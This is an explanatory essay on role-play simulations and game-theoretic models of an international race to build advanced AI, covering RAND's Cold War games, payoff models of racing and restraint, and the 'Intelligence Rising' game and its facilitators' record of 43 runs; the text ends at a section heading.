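# Role-play simulations of coordination failure over advanced AI

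## What these exercises are and where they came from

In role-play simulations of coordination failure over advanced AI, people act as governments, AI companies and other institutions, make decisions as the technology improves, and see where those decisions lead together. Researchers, think tanks and universities have run them since 2017, some to train people who work on AI policy, others to explore how events might unfold. Staff at the RAND Corporation, a research institute then funded by the US Air Force, developed most of the method in the 1950s to study the Cold War.

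In the AI game *Intelligence Rising*, four teams might play the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. If, after several rounds, they sign a treaty to slow down work on the most powerful AI systems, the facilitator, who leads the session and describes events, secretly asks each team whether it will keep the treaty or try to break it. Cheating is harder if the teams earlier put more effort into verification, meaning ways of checking that everyone complies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 runs of the game. Few runs produced such a treaty, and when one did, at least one team with large research resources usually tried to break it.

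### Temptation, fear and promises

A coordination failure is an outcome that is worse for all parties than one they could have reached together. For example, two states fail to coordinate if both rush out unsafe systems when both would have preferred safe ones two years later. If one state gains at the other's expense, that is an ordinary conflict of interest. Incentives, mistrust and missing information are distinct mechanisms that can each cause coordination failure.

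Temptation is the simplest. A team faces it when it does better by breaking the agreement, whatever the others do. If its rivals hold back, it gets ahead of them, and if they don't, it avoids falling behind. If every team reasons this way, they all race, even though each would prefer that they all hold back. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the example of a Microsoft team that signs a treaty against advancing AI until the safety research is complete, but secretly continues.

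A team can break a treaty out of fear, even if it has no wish to cheat. Suppose a team prefers shared restraint to every other outcome, including winning, but holding back alone would be a disaster for it. It will keep the treaty only if it is confident enough that the others will too. Two teams with these preferences can both defect (break the agreement, or choose private advantage over the jointly better course) and both regret it. A related fear appears late in many runs of *Intelligence Rising*, when the team in second place attacks to stop the leader from deploying its system.

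The remaining problem is that a treaty can be worth little even when a government means what it signs and its rival believes it is sincere, because neither government can bind its successors or show what goes on inside its laboratories. In *Intelligence Rising*, the American team faces an election every two turns. The facilitators found that when the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, other teams could often no longer rely on what the United States had agreed to.

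These mechanisms call for different remedies. Penalties or a share in the gains can reduce temptation, and good information about the other side's intentions can reduce fear. A promise becomes credible when breaking it would hurt whoever made it, or when inspectors can detect a breach in time for others to respond. But a secret answer of "break it" looks the same whichever mechanism produced it, so an observer who only counts broken treaties learns little about which remedy would have helped. RAND's rules of the 1950s partly addressed this by letting a player submit, and the referee demand, a written account of the reasons for a move and the results the player expected. Such accounts are of limited use because people are poor at explaining their own decisions.

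### Formats, roles and rulings

These exercises are all serious games, which people play to teach, train or investigate rather than to entertain. They differ mostly in size and in how much of the world the designers fix in advance.

The tabletop exercise is the most common format. People take roles and talk through their decisions in a scenario that a facilitator reveals in stages, usually over an afternoon or a day. In the simplest versions, players only discuss, and their choices don't affect what happens next. A matrix game adds a procedure for deciding what happens. Usually, a player states an action, its intended result and the reasons it would work. Other players give reasons it would not, and the facilitator weighs the two sides, often with a roll of dice. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a more numerical variant, in which a matrix compares the resources that each side commits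 to an action.

A megagame brings together several dozen or more players in one room, divided into many teams and overseen by a staff of referees. Much of its interest comes from rumour, delay and quarrels inside teams, which a game with eight players cannot easily produce. A multi-day wargame can last a week or longer, takes months or even a year to prepare, and needs several facilitators and note-takers, but its designers can model complicated interactions in much finer detail. The formats overlap. *Intelligence Rising*, for example, is a tabletop exercise, but its conference runs had up to 60 players.

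The players make the decisions, but the role the organisers ask them to take is less clear than it sounds. In *Experimental Games and Bargaining Theory*, Schelling distinguished playing a country as one believes it would act from playing it as one believes it ought to act in its own interest. When a player breaks a treaty, the move is a guess about the government's behaviour in the first kind of game and closer to advice in the second. Many players switch between the two without noticing.

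In a small exercise, the facilitator alone runs the simulated world in which the players act. Larger exercises have a white cell, a group responsible for adjudication, which means deciding the consequences of what players do. *Political Gaming* (Bloomfield, 1959), a lecture at the US Army War College by an MIT political scientist, described a further division of labour at RAND. Umpires ruled on whether a move was plausible, while a separate "nature" team introduced new events and enlivened play when it slowed. After play, the teams hold a debrief, in which they learn what the others had hidden and discuss what happened and why. Bloomfield reported that nearly everyone involved thought the debrief was perhaps the most valuable part, but he advised against holding it immediately because players need time to come out of their roles.

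Adjudication deserves more suspicion than any other part of a game. When a team submits an action, someone decides whether it is feasible, what follows from it, and which other teams hear about it. Fixed rules make these rulings repeatable but leave no room for actions the designers did not foresee. An adjudicator with free judgement can handle any action, but the result then depends partly on the adjudicator's theory of the world. For example, Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that nationalising an AI company is easier for the Chinese team than for the American one. When the American team tries it, the facilitator may demand additional checks to represent opposition in Congress or a court challenge. This may well be a fair picture of the two countries, but the facilitator partly supplied it, so a hundred more runs under the same ruling would not make it better evidence.

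### What a game is for

Elizabeth Bartels, a game designer and researcher at RAND, sorted policy games by purpose in her 2020 dissertation, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise her scheme. A system exploration game collects experts' ideas of how a problem works and how it may develop. Its organisers might ask which institutions matter in a race to advanced AI. A game of alternative conditions compares decisions across different settings, for instance with and without inspectors, so it needs several runs that are otherwise similar. An innovation game looks for new options, such as an unfamiliar form of treaty, and a single good idea can make it worthwhile. An evaluation game measures what the players do against a standard set beforehand. For example, it might test whether the team playing the government followed its own emergency plan, and whether the plan was any good.

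All four purposes require someone to collect data for use after the game, but teaching does not. A teaching game succeeds if the players learn something, even if nobody records their moves. Bartels considers the benefits of games for military education well documented, and Lawfare's broader classification of wargames also lists teaching as a separate category, alongside exploration and analysis.

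The distinction matters in practice because the two aims call for different designs. A teacher wants drama, quick consequences and a memorable mistake, while an analyst wants those things only if they are realistic. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, say they sped up technological progress in their game, partly to make it more engaging. That is sensible for a workshop, but it means that one cannot use the frequency of last-minute panics in such a game to estimate their frequency in the world. *Intelligence Rising* is primarily a teaching game, though its facilitators have also drawn insights about strategy from it, and much of the literature on AI exercises similarly serves both aims.

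### From the Cold War to AI

Games of this kind predate RAND. Bloomfield credits the German army with joint military and political games in the early 1930s, including one about how to deal with Poland without provoking France, and describes Japanese "table-top maneuvers" in the summer of 1941. The modern form took shape at RAND out of a quarrel between its mathematicians and its social scientists, who each built a "Cold War Game". *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) reconstructs both games from the archives.

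The mathematicians wanted a game regular enough to test strategies scientifically. Between them, the players ran nineteen countries with five-commodity economies, and they could see one another's boards. They read the effects of a hydrogen bomb from a table, which set the loss for one class of attack at 50 per cent of capital and 30 per cent of population. In one round the American and Soviet sides opened with hydrogen bombs, and the player in charge of the Middle East then occupied both countries.

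The social scientists, among them Hans Speier and Herbert Goldhamer, thought this absurd. They played their own version four times between February 1955 and April 1956, and no play ended in nuclear war. In the last and most intensive play, thirteen team members, including three senior foreign service officers, worked almost full-time for a month. Teams for the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe gave written moves to the referees, who could leak them, garble them or pass them on. A "Committee on Nature" introduced famines, deaths and inventions. The American team could follow whatever strategy it thought best, while the others had to act as they judged their governments would.

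Emery attributes this restraint to realism, which made players feel the seriousness of what they were doing. W. P. Davison of RAND wrote at the time of a "sense of crushing responsibility" among them. This reading is plausible, but the two games also differed in their rules, pace, secrecy and players, and Emery concedes that the mathematicians' players may just have been pushing the boundaries of the game. The comparison shows only that one institute gamed the same conflict in the same few years and got opposite outcomes from different designs, which is rather uncomfortable for anyone reading about AI games.

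The method had reached MIT before *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (Goldhamer and Speier, 1959) described it in an academic journal. Davison directed a game there while on leave from RAND, and in the autumn of 1958 Bloomfield ran a three-day exercise for senior scholars and officials, with ten teams and a scenario involving a coup in Poland. *Three Experiments in Political Gaming* (1959) appeared a year later as a teaching note in an American political science journal. At Northwestern University, Harold Guetzkow instead had students play invented countries with numerical resources, so that the results would reflect the structure of the situation rather than the players' notions of how Russians behave. Bloomfield preferred what he called the "reality game", but saw the case for both. He considered the successes in education the clearest, found the value for research more controversial,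 and called prediction "the ultimate temerity". That assessment is still sound.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped found the theory of bargaining and deterrence, brought crisis games to people in power. In August 1961, as the Berlin Wall was going up, the US Defense Department planned a weekend game about Berlin for officials from the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and the CIA. *Proposed Game on the Berlin Situation* (Nitze, 1961) sets out the procedure. A Red and a Blue team of up to four people each would simultaneously write down a full strategy, covering their next moves, the replies they expected, and what they would do after each reply. A Control team would project the two strategies forward, add the acts of other countries and some bad luck, and give each side its own incomplete report. After four such sessions, the teams would read each other's papers, separately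 judge the likely outcome, and discuss the game together.

In his plan, Nitze described the game as practice in reading an enemy's intentions from his actions and conveying one's own, and told participants not to expect predictions or a test of policies. The Hoover Institution's archive record, *BERLIN CRISIS Game, 1961*, however, describes the game as designed to test how America should respond. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at the Hoover Institution, says that play stopped near the status quo, after some conventional fighting, with both sides convinced that they had won. Three years later, Schelling defended crisis games in an exchange of drafts with two RAND colleagues. Levine, Schelling and Jones (1991) published the exchange in *Crisis games 27 years later* because the argument had persisted.

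Researchers were late to apply role-play to AI strategy. Gruetzemacher and colleagues date the first such exercise to July 2017, when Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute tried one with Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Avin and colleagues give reasons for using role-play that would have been familiar at RAND. They argue that it suits problems in which outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several parties, nobody can list the options properly, and large organisations may have to work together.

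For two years they ran it with hardly any rules. Players chose their own roles and actions, each turn covered a year or two, and the facilitator decided the results, sometimes with the help of a random number. In one run, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. That run ended in 2035 with 17.1 per cent unemployment and press reports that someone had built artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Sources in the story were between 25 and 75 per cent confident that it was safe.

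The Hoover Institution notes that wargames do not predict what will happen but can help explain how an outcome came about. Judging these exercises therefore requires evidence on three questions. The first is how often players race, make agreements and break them, and under which rules. The second is whether real decision-makers would do the same with careers, voters and armies at stake. The third is what the players learn, and whether it is true. A game can be a poor guide to how presidents would act and still teach its players something, but a vivid game built on a wrong model of the world will teach them that model.

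## Formal models of an AI race and the rules that put them into play

In the simplest model of an AI race, two states each choose to race or hold back without knowing what the other will do. Each of the four combinations of choices gives a state a payoff, a number for how good it judges the outcome to be. Players in a role-play may never see such numbers, but the rules about who wins, how much harm an accident does and who learns of a breach affect their incentives in much the same way.

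### How a dilemma becomes a problem of trust

Two mathematicians at RAND, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. In the version below, the first number in each cell is State A's payoff and the second is State B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets 5 instead of 3 by racing if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

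Now suppose a state racing alone gets only 2, perhaps because it would have to rush out a system it might not be able to control.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. If B holds back, A now does best to hold back too, so mutual restraint has become an equilibrium, meaning that neither state can gain by changing its choice alone. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, because a state that holds back alone gets 0. With these payoffs, A should hold back only if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If A's payoff from being left behind were −3 instead of 0, it would need to be more than 80 per cent confident.

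The two games differ in whether racing alone is worth more than holding back together. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 in their own table, arguing that cooperation may also reduce the risk of military escalation. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) instead dispute the value of racing. Advocates of a race assume that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that this assumption implies a race would be extremely dangerous, because it would raise the risks of war between great powers and of losing control of the technology.

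*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a simple formula for how likely disaster must be before restraint becomes stable. Let victory be worth W, disaster be a loss of D, and q be the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. If nobody builds the system, everyone gets 0. Racing alone is worth (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative once q exceeds W/(W + D). If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 10 per cent. It reaches 50 per cent only if disaster is no worse than victory is good.

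The harm from losing the race doesn't appear in this threshold because the post assumes that if both sides hold back, nobody builds the system, so nobody loses. That omission is surprising, given how often people cite this harm as the reason to race. The harm does affect how much trust the states need, as in the example above.

### When shared risk makes restraint stable

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) instead assumes that exactly one of two countries will build AGI, whatever they choose. Each country chooses a baseline or an accelerated pace, once and at the same time, and accelerating takes resources away from reducing risk. The first country to reach AGI gets A, and the other gets a smaller benefit, B, from adopting it. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates,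 the slower country comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which covers misuse, loss of control and great-power conflict. The countries have the same information and agree on the benefits and risks.

The table below gives one country's expected payoffs. The numbers are an illustration with A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2.

| Own pace | Rival's pace | Expected payoff | If c = 2 | If c = 3 |
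|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 4 | 3 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 1.6 | 0.6 |

A country that accelerates while its rival stays at baseline gains (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 2.4 here, and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, it is a coordination game (here a stag hunt) and mutual restraint is stable.

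However, mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium in this model no matter how large the shared risk c is. Once the rival has accelerated, a country loses c whatever it does, and it still gains 2.4 by accelerating too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes a similar idea further in a model where the winner gets nearly everything. There, the size of the catastrophe does not affect whether a player deploys its system. A greater risk only widens the paper's "suicide region", the conditions in which rational players deploy even though they expect to end up worse off.

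RAND's result depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that strategies could change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. In that case, a country could reduce the danger by holding back even while its rival raced, and it would want to if the potential harm were great enough.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) make the risk of catastrophe depend on how carefully the winner behaved. A state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that wins after pausing is safe. If two states are evenly matched, the loser gets nothing, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, then by their formulas both race when the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between about 1.6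 and 8.9 times, the states are in a stag hunt, and above that each pauses whatever the other does. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. When one state is well ahead, the model has another possible outcome, which models with identical players leave out, where the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern in a model of two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and disaster is possible only while the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of that research. At low risk, lasting restraint isn't an equilibrium if the firms start level. At moderate risk, either racing or restraint can be an equilibrium, and at high risk the firms no longer race without limit. Faster safety research favours restraint but doesn't by itself rule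 out a race, even when it advances almost as fast as the firms' capabilities can.

In all of the models, a small shared risk doesn't stop the race, but the results differ when the risk is large. Much of the difference depends on whether one party can still make the world safer when the other is already racing, which is a question about technology and politics that can't be answered with game theory.

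### Retaliation and the last turn

States that meet repeatedly can punish each other. Suppose they play the first table over and over, and each threatens to race forever after the other's first breach. Each values a payoff next turn at δ times the same payoff now, a payoff two turns away at δ², and so on. Permanent restraint is then worth 3/(1 − δ). A breach brings 5 now and 1 in every later turn, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when

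3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or δ ≥ 0.5.

At δ = 0.4, restraint is worth 5 and a breach about 5.7. At δ = 0.6, restraint is worth 7.5 and a breach 6.5. The weight δ reflects both patience and the chance that there will be a next turn. If a facilitator rolls a die after each turn and ends the game 60 per cent of the time, δ can't be higher than 0.4, and even perfectly patient players have reason to cheat.

Abraham and colleagues adapt this reasoning to a race that ends when someone builds AGI. In each round, AGI fails to appear with probability p, and the countries collect interim returns from ordinary progress in AI. These are C each if both hold back, D each if both accelerate, and F for a country that accelerates alone. With the threat of permanent retaliation, restraint holds if

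c + [p/(1 − p)](C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

The left side is what the cheating country gives up by ending restraint for good, and the right side is what it gains in the round it cheats. Take the earlier numbers with c = 2, which gave a prisoner's dilemma in a single play, and let C = 3, D = 1 and F = 5. If AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving each round, restraint is worth 9 and cheating 8.2. If the chance is 80 per cent, restraint is worth 6.75 and cheating about 6.97. The same agreement is therefore harder to keep when AGI looks close, even if the countries' preferences stay the same.

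*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, starts with a single prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation gives the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. Root then adds repeated play, possible preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that come with AGI breakthroughs, and finds that each makes competition worse. The final version includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, proliferation, and AI systems with goals their developers did not intend. These risks could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. Both RAND papers find the best prospects for cooperation in dangers that the two countries share.

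A known last turn removes the threat of retaliation altogether. Suppose everyone knows a game based on the first table lasts four turns. In the fourth, nobody can punish a breach later, so both teams race. In the third, they know the fourth will be a race whatever they do, so a breach brings no later penalty and they race again. The same reasoning applies to the second turn and then the first. Game theorists call this backward induction. Two teams sharing a fishery would have the same reason to overfish, so the result isn't specific to AI. If a treaty collapses just before the end of a workshop, the timetable may have caused it.

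The argument doesn't work in a stag hunt, because a team that expects the others to hold back does best to hold back too, even on the last turn. A late betrayal in such a game suggests mistrust, or a player who values winning more than the designer assumed. If the arrival of AGI really would settle the contest, a last turn is realistic, and a rush just before it belongs in the game. The problem arises when the game ends only because the session has run out of time. To avoid this, designers can hide the number of turns or end play at an event within the story. They can also run the same scenario at two lengths. If the betrayals move with the last turn, the length of the game is probably causing them.

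### Turning a model into rules

The most direct way to put these tables into play is to have teams write down their choices and reveal them simultaneously, as the teams in the Berlin game of 1961 did with their strategies. Each team then still has to fear being the only one to hold back. If one team instead moves first and openly, mutual restraint becomes easy to reach in a stag hunt, because the second team does best to copy the first team's restraint, but it stays hard in a prisoner's dilemma, because the second team still gains by racing. A designer who runs the game with both simultaneous and sequential moves can therefore learn whether fear or temptation was driving the players.

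When a game allows secrecy, players learn what they lose by being unable to respond quickly to cheating. In the repeated game above, restraint requires δ to be at least 0.5 if a breach is discovered after one turn. If discovery takes two turns, the cheat receives the payoff of 5 twice, and the requirement rises to about 0.71. Fudenberg and Koh find the same effect in their model when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, since a longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

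But secrecy about who is ahead may have the opposite effect. Roussel and colleagues expect that states less sure of their relative position would have more reason to pause, following earlier work in which knowing too much about a rival's progress encouraged teams to neglect safety. A game that hides both treaty breaches and research progress mixes these effects, so a designer who wants to teach the value of inspections would do better to keep progress public and hide only the breaches.

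The rules for losing matter at least as much. A team can lose by falling behind the others, or all of them can lose in a catastrophe. Players learn to race if the game scores only their own success, and they have little left to decide if every race ends in certain disaster. The choice is most instructive when a team can improve its own position by making everyone less safe. *Intelligence Rising* uses dice rolls for both safety and treaty compliance, and experimenters have studied shared risk in the laboratory.

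Designers might also ban talk, allow only public statements, or let teams negotiate in private. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise doesn't remove the temptation to defect, so players who negotiate freely learn how little an unenforced agreement may be worth. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* argues that in a stag hunt, a treaty doesn't strictly need enforcement once each side is sure that the other will comply. Talk may provide that assurance, but in the second table a state that intends to race gets 2 if its rival holds back and 1 if its rival races, so it would promise restraint too. Teams that can only talk may not discover the deception until the other side races.

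Checks on compliance give those words some support. Suppose inspectors detect a breach early enough for the other side to respond, reducing the cheater's payoff from 5 to 1. In the first table, cheating then has a lower average payoff than restraint if inspectors catch more than half of all breaches. Abraham and colleagues stress that a threat of punishment is useful only if countries can detect cheating. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that verification slows the race during development but makes the final stage, when a player might break out, less stable. A game that stops once the inspectors arrive would not show this effect. Making teams commit resources to inspection several turns before they need it is also instructive, because they have to give up some progress while the danger still looks remote.

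### Who chooses the payoffs

If a designer raises c from 2 to 3 in RAND's model, racing stops being the only rational choice and a treaty becomes a rational option. It is therefore fair to object that whoever chooses the payoffs largely chooses the result. Many different payoffs are defensible. Abraham and colleagues note that their conclusions could change if the second country to get AGI benefited from the first's work, or if haste caused small accidents and a public backlash that slowed the leader down. One country might also be better able to push the risks onto others.

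For a game with fixed payoffs, this objection is right about how often players race, because more runs can't correct a wrong payoff, just as they can't correct a wrong ruling. Such a game can still show whether players understand their incentives, or how their behaviour changes when the designer alters only one rule.

Free-form play offers a partial answer, because the players can change the payoffs. In the RAND example with c = 2, suppose the teams agree that whoever reaches AGI first will hand over 2 of its 10 units of benefit. A falls to 8 and B rises to 4, so the gain from accelerating alone drops from 2.4 to 1.2. That is less than c, so mutual restraint becomes stable. A player might also propose sanctions, a joint laboratory or something nobody had considered. Exercises vary in how much room they leave for such ideas. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, the players act as senior advisers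 to the US president, discuss courses of action that their staffs present and recommend what to do.

Adjudication still limits this freedom. An adjudicator who thinks a winner would never hand over its gains will return A to 10 and B to 2.

Free-form play has a clearer advantage in handling beliefs. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries judge the danger alike, whereas players bring their own views. A team may refuse a treaty because it doubts that the technology is dangerous or because it expects to be cheated, and the organisers can tell which if they ask each team to estimate the risk before it moves.

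## Intelligence Rising and its facilitators' record of 43 games

*Intelligence Rising* is a game played in a single afternoon that includes most of the incentives in these models. Its teams compete for a prize, share the risk of a catastrophe, can act in secret, and may sign treaties that nobody can fully enforce. Three of its facilitators have described what happened in 43 games.

The game grew out of the three-person exercise of 2017, which "did not end well", according to the *Intelligence Rising* page of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. Because players chose their roles freely in the early runs, the stories varied so much that Avin and colleagues found it hard to identify patterns in them. Those runs did suggest which roles mattered. Teams that neither did advanced AI research nor governed those doing it had few actions available and rarely affected the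 outcome. In late summer 2019, the designers spent five days in Oxford building a structured version around two governments and two companies. The game moved online in 2020 because of the pandemic. When groups began meeting in person again in 2022, they kept using the online materials on laptops and phones.

### How a turn works

The usual teams are the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent, though Microsoft and Baidu have also appeared. Most teams have two or three players. Each turn represents two years and takes about half an hour. The designers' introductory slides for players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, allow for four to six turns.

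Every team has a score for hard power (military force), soft power (influence over opinion, talent and other states), cyber power and budget. It also has a stock of "AI talent", which stands for researchers, data and computing power together. A turn then has three steps:

1. The teams negotiate, openly or in private.
2. Each team chooses two policy actions, at least one of them public, and assigns all its AI talent to research projects, which it may keep secret. It commits to these choices without knowing what the others have chosen.
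3. The facilitator resolves all the moves together, tells teams privately what came of their secret ones, and describes the new state of the world.

A policy action can be anything the players can describe, such as a naval blockade, a visa programme for researchers or the theft of a rival's work. The limit of two means that teams have to prioritise. If the American team uses one action to try to win the next election, it has one left for everything else in those two years.

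The facilitator settles most actions by rolling several six-sided dice, and each 5 or 6 counts as a success. An action that needs only one success works a third of the time with one die, 56 per cent with two, and 80 per cent with four. A strong team can therefore make success likely but not certain.

Research follows a technology tree, a chart of which advances depend on which. The first structured version had many branches, and some players felt so overwhelmed that they chose at random. The online version has two lanes, one for language and models of the world, the other for systems that learn by trial and reward in increasingly complex environments. Each advance makes new products and capabilities available. In the slides, a general language model gives a team one more unit of talent, a product based on it adds one to the budget, and automated propaganda adds one to soft power. Such gains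 help a team do more research, so a small early lead can grow.

New technologies also bring "concerns", harmful side effects that players can try to reduce with their actions. Global stability, a score that starts at 7 out of 10, falls when nobody deals with these concerns or when the United States and China commit hostile acts against each other. It replaced "world chaos", a similar measure in the first structured version.

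The fourth and last level of the tree is radically transformative AI, with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. One form is AGI, which in the game means a single system that pursues its own goals. The other is "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of specialised systems that together can do what a general system could.

A team wins if it develops either form safely, or if its score for hard power, soft power, cyber power or budget stays at least three points above the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero or if any team develops transformative AI without sufficient safety measures. The slides list no separate victory for teams that agree to build neither form.

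Two further rules affect cooperation. A die roll decides the American election held every two turns, but the facilitator also considers unemployment, the economy and foreign interference. The secret question described at the start, which asks each team whether it will keep a treaty, is optional.

### Why two deployments are worse than one

A team that reaches the last level can deploy its system or wait. If it deploys, the facilitator rolls to see whether the system is safe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that more than one team often reaches that level on the final turn. Each team then gets a separate roll, and if any system is unsafe, the scenario ends badly for everyone.

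Suppose, for illustration, that each system has a 70% chance of being safe and that the rolls are independent. The chance that all the deployed systems are safe is then 70% with one team, 49% with two and about 34% with three.

| Teams that deploy | All safe, if each system has a 0.7 chance | All safe, if each system has a 0.9 chance |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Two | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Three | 0.34 | 0.73 |

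If three teams deploy systems, each can truthfully claim that its own will probably be safe, even though at least one of the three will probably be unsafe.

A second team that deploys cuts everyone's chance of avoiding catastrophe from 0.70 to 0.49, but it may deploy anyway because it dislikes living under its rival's system. Suppose the team values a safe world in which it has its own system at 1, a catastrophe at 0, and a safe world in which only its rivals have one at *v*. If one rival is already deploying, waiting is worth 0.7*v* and deploying is worth 0.49, so the team deploys when *v* is below 0.7. If two rivals are deploying, waiting is worth 0.49*v* and deploying 0.34, so the threshold is again 0.7. The threshold doesn't depend on how many teams are already deploying, so if every team puts *v* below 0.7, they all deploy.

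Making each system safer raises the threshold. At 0.9, a team joins unless it values a rival's safe victory at more than nine tenths of its own. Safety research still helps a great deal, because three deployers at 0.9 are safer than one at 0.7, but it also makes joining more attractive. An agreement that protects the losers raises *v* instead. After years of running the game, the facilitators came to think that a good ending often requires guarantees of each state's autonomy and values, and this calculation offers one possible reason.

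Independence is the most doubtful assumption here. If China steals Alphabet's finished system and deploys an exact copy, the two may well both fail or both work, in which case the chance that both are safe stays close to 0.70. Theft is very common in the game, so separate rolls could overstate the danger in some endings. But a thief may lack the safety research the system needs.

### How the facilitators compiled their record

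Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues published their study in the journal *Futures* in February 2025. It covers 43 runs between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours of play. Shahar Avin facilitated 20 of them, James Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15, and some runs had more than one facilitator. All three had helped design the game and co-wrote the paper.

Five runs took place at conferences of effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, many of whose members work on risks from AI. Existing groups arranged the other 38. These groups included seven think tanks and other non-governmental organisations, seven university courses, six student groups, six training courses outside universities, four AI companies and two insurance companies. Governments are not among the named categories. In at least 39 of the 43 runs, some players worked in AI development or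 governance or were training to do so.

After each run, the facilitators were supposed to fill in a form with an account of the main events and a ranking of eleven themes, including agreements, military threats and espionage. They completed it for 17 runs, or 40 per cent. They also wrote a report for the client for about a quarter of the runs.

Alexander Saeri, the only author who had not facilitated, led the pooling of the facilitators' impressions. He gave each facilitator the forms from their own runs to jog their memory. The three separately listed answers to the same questions about what policymakers should know, which storylines and behaviours kept recurring, and how their own views had changed. They then met to put the answers on virtual sticky notes, sort them into clusters and discuss each cluster.

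This procedure makes it harder for one person's favourite story to dominate. But it doesn't produce counts, so the findings describe frequency with words like "often", "usually" and "in quite a few games".

### What usually happened

When research was public, the technology companies almost always ended up racing each other. In most runs, states also raced each other indirectly by funding companies, backing them or buying their services. States competed directly in a large minority of runs. A government often had to take over a company to do this, because companies had more research capacity than governments.

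The teams tended to form blocs along national lines. Players for China and its technology company spent most turns planning at the same table, although the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams and nobody had told them to cooperate. The American government often had to offer its companies something, such as favourable regulation, to win their cooperation, and they went behind its back much more often than Chinese companies did with their government.

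Most runs involved deception, with teams publicly criticising others for underhanded tactics they used themselves in private. The facilitators list theft of AI systems or research secrets among the most common events, and it frequently surprised the victims late in the game. Surprisingly often, one bloc led in AI research while the other led in cyber power, so a single theft on the final turn could wipe out a lead built over a decade of simulated time. The facilitators also observed that building up armies can be less destabilising than building up cyber power, perhaps because rivals can see armies growing. This fits the earlier result that, in repeated play, restraint is harder to sustain when rivals take longer to notice a breach.

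In quite a few runs, the bloc in second place attacked the leader with cyber operations or military force. Players used nuclear weapons in a few. Military conflict never improved an endgame. It destroyed data centres, talent and safety research, and gave the survivors a strong reason to deploy quickly. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, was another source of conflict. In around a third of the most recent runs, China moved against the island mainly because of computing power. Disruption to the chip supply tended to slow AI progress without stopping it.

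In the few runs where teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, the facilitators report that usually at least one team broke the agreement. This could happen even if players mostly kept their promises. If four teams each have an 80 per cent chance of keeping a treaty, independently of one another, all four keep it only 41 per cent of the time. At least one breach is more likely than not whenever each team's chance of keeping the treaty is below about 84 per cent.

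Government teams tended to react to problems instead of anticipating them, and the facilitators say that this slowness nearly always reduced stability. In their example, stability fell from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, though they don't say whether this is an average. Some government players were still working on misinformation and data governance while companies were pursuing radically transformative AI. In some runs, governments acted strongly on safety early but later turned to other matters.

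Late in the game, the two blocs often negotiated, but under time pressure they usually failed to find terms that satisfied both. Companies cut corners on safety after spending much of the game telling governments how important it was. No team in the observed runs delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every run.

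Chance is unlikely to explain this last result. If all 43 runs had reached the choice, a true rate of delay above about 7 per cent would have given at least a 95 per cent chance of seeing one or more delays. But a team gains nothing under the rules by waiting on the final turn, because play is about to stop, so the last-turn effect could produce the same behaviour.

### What came before the good endings

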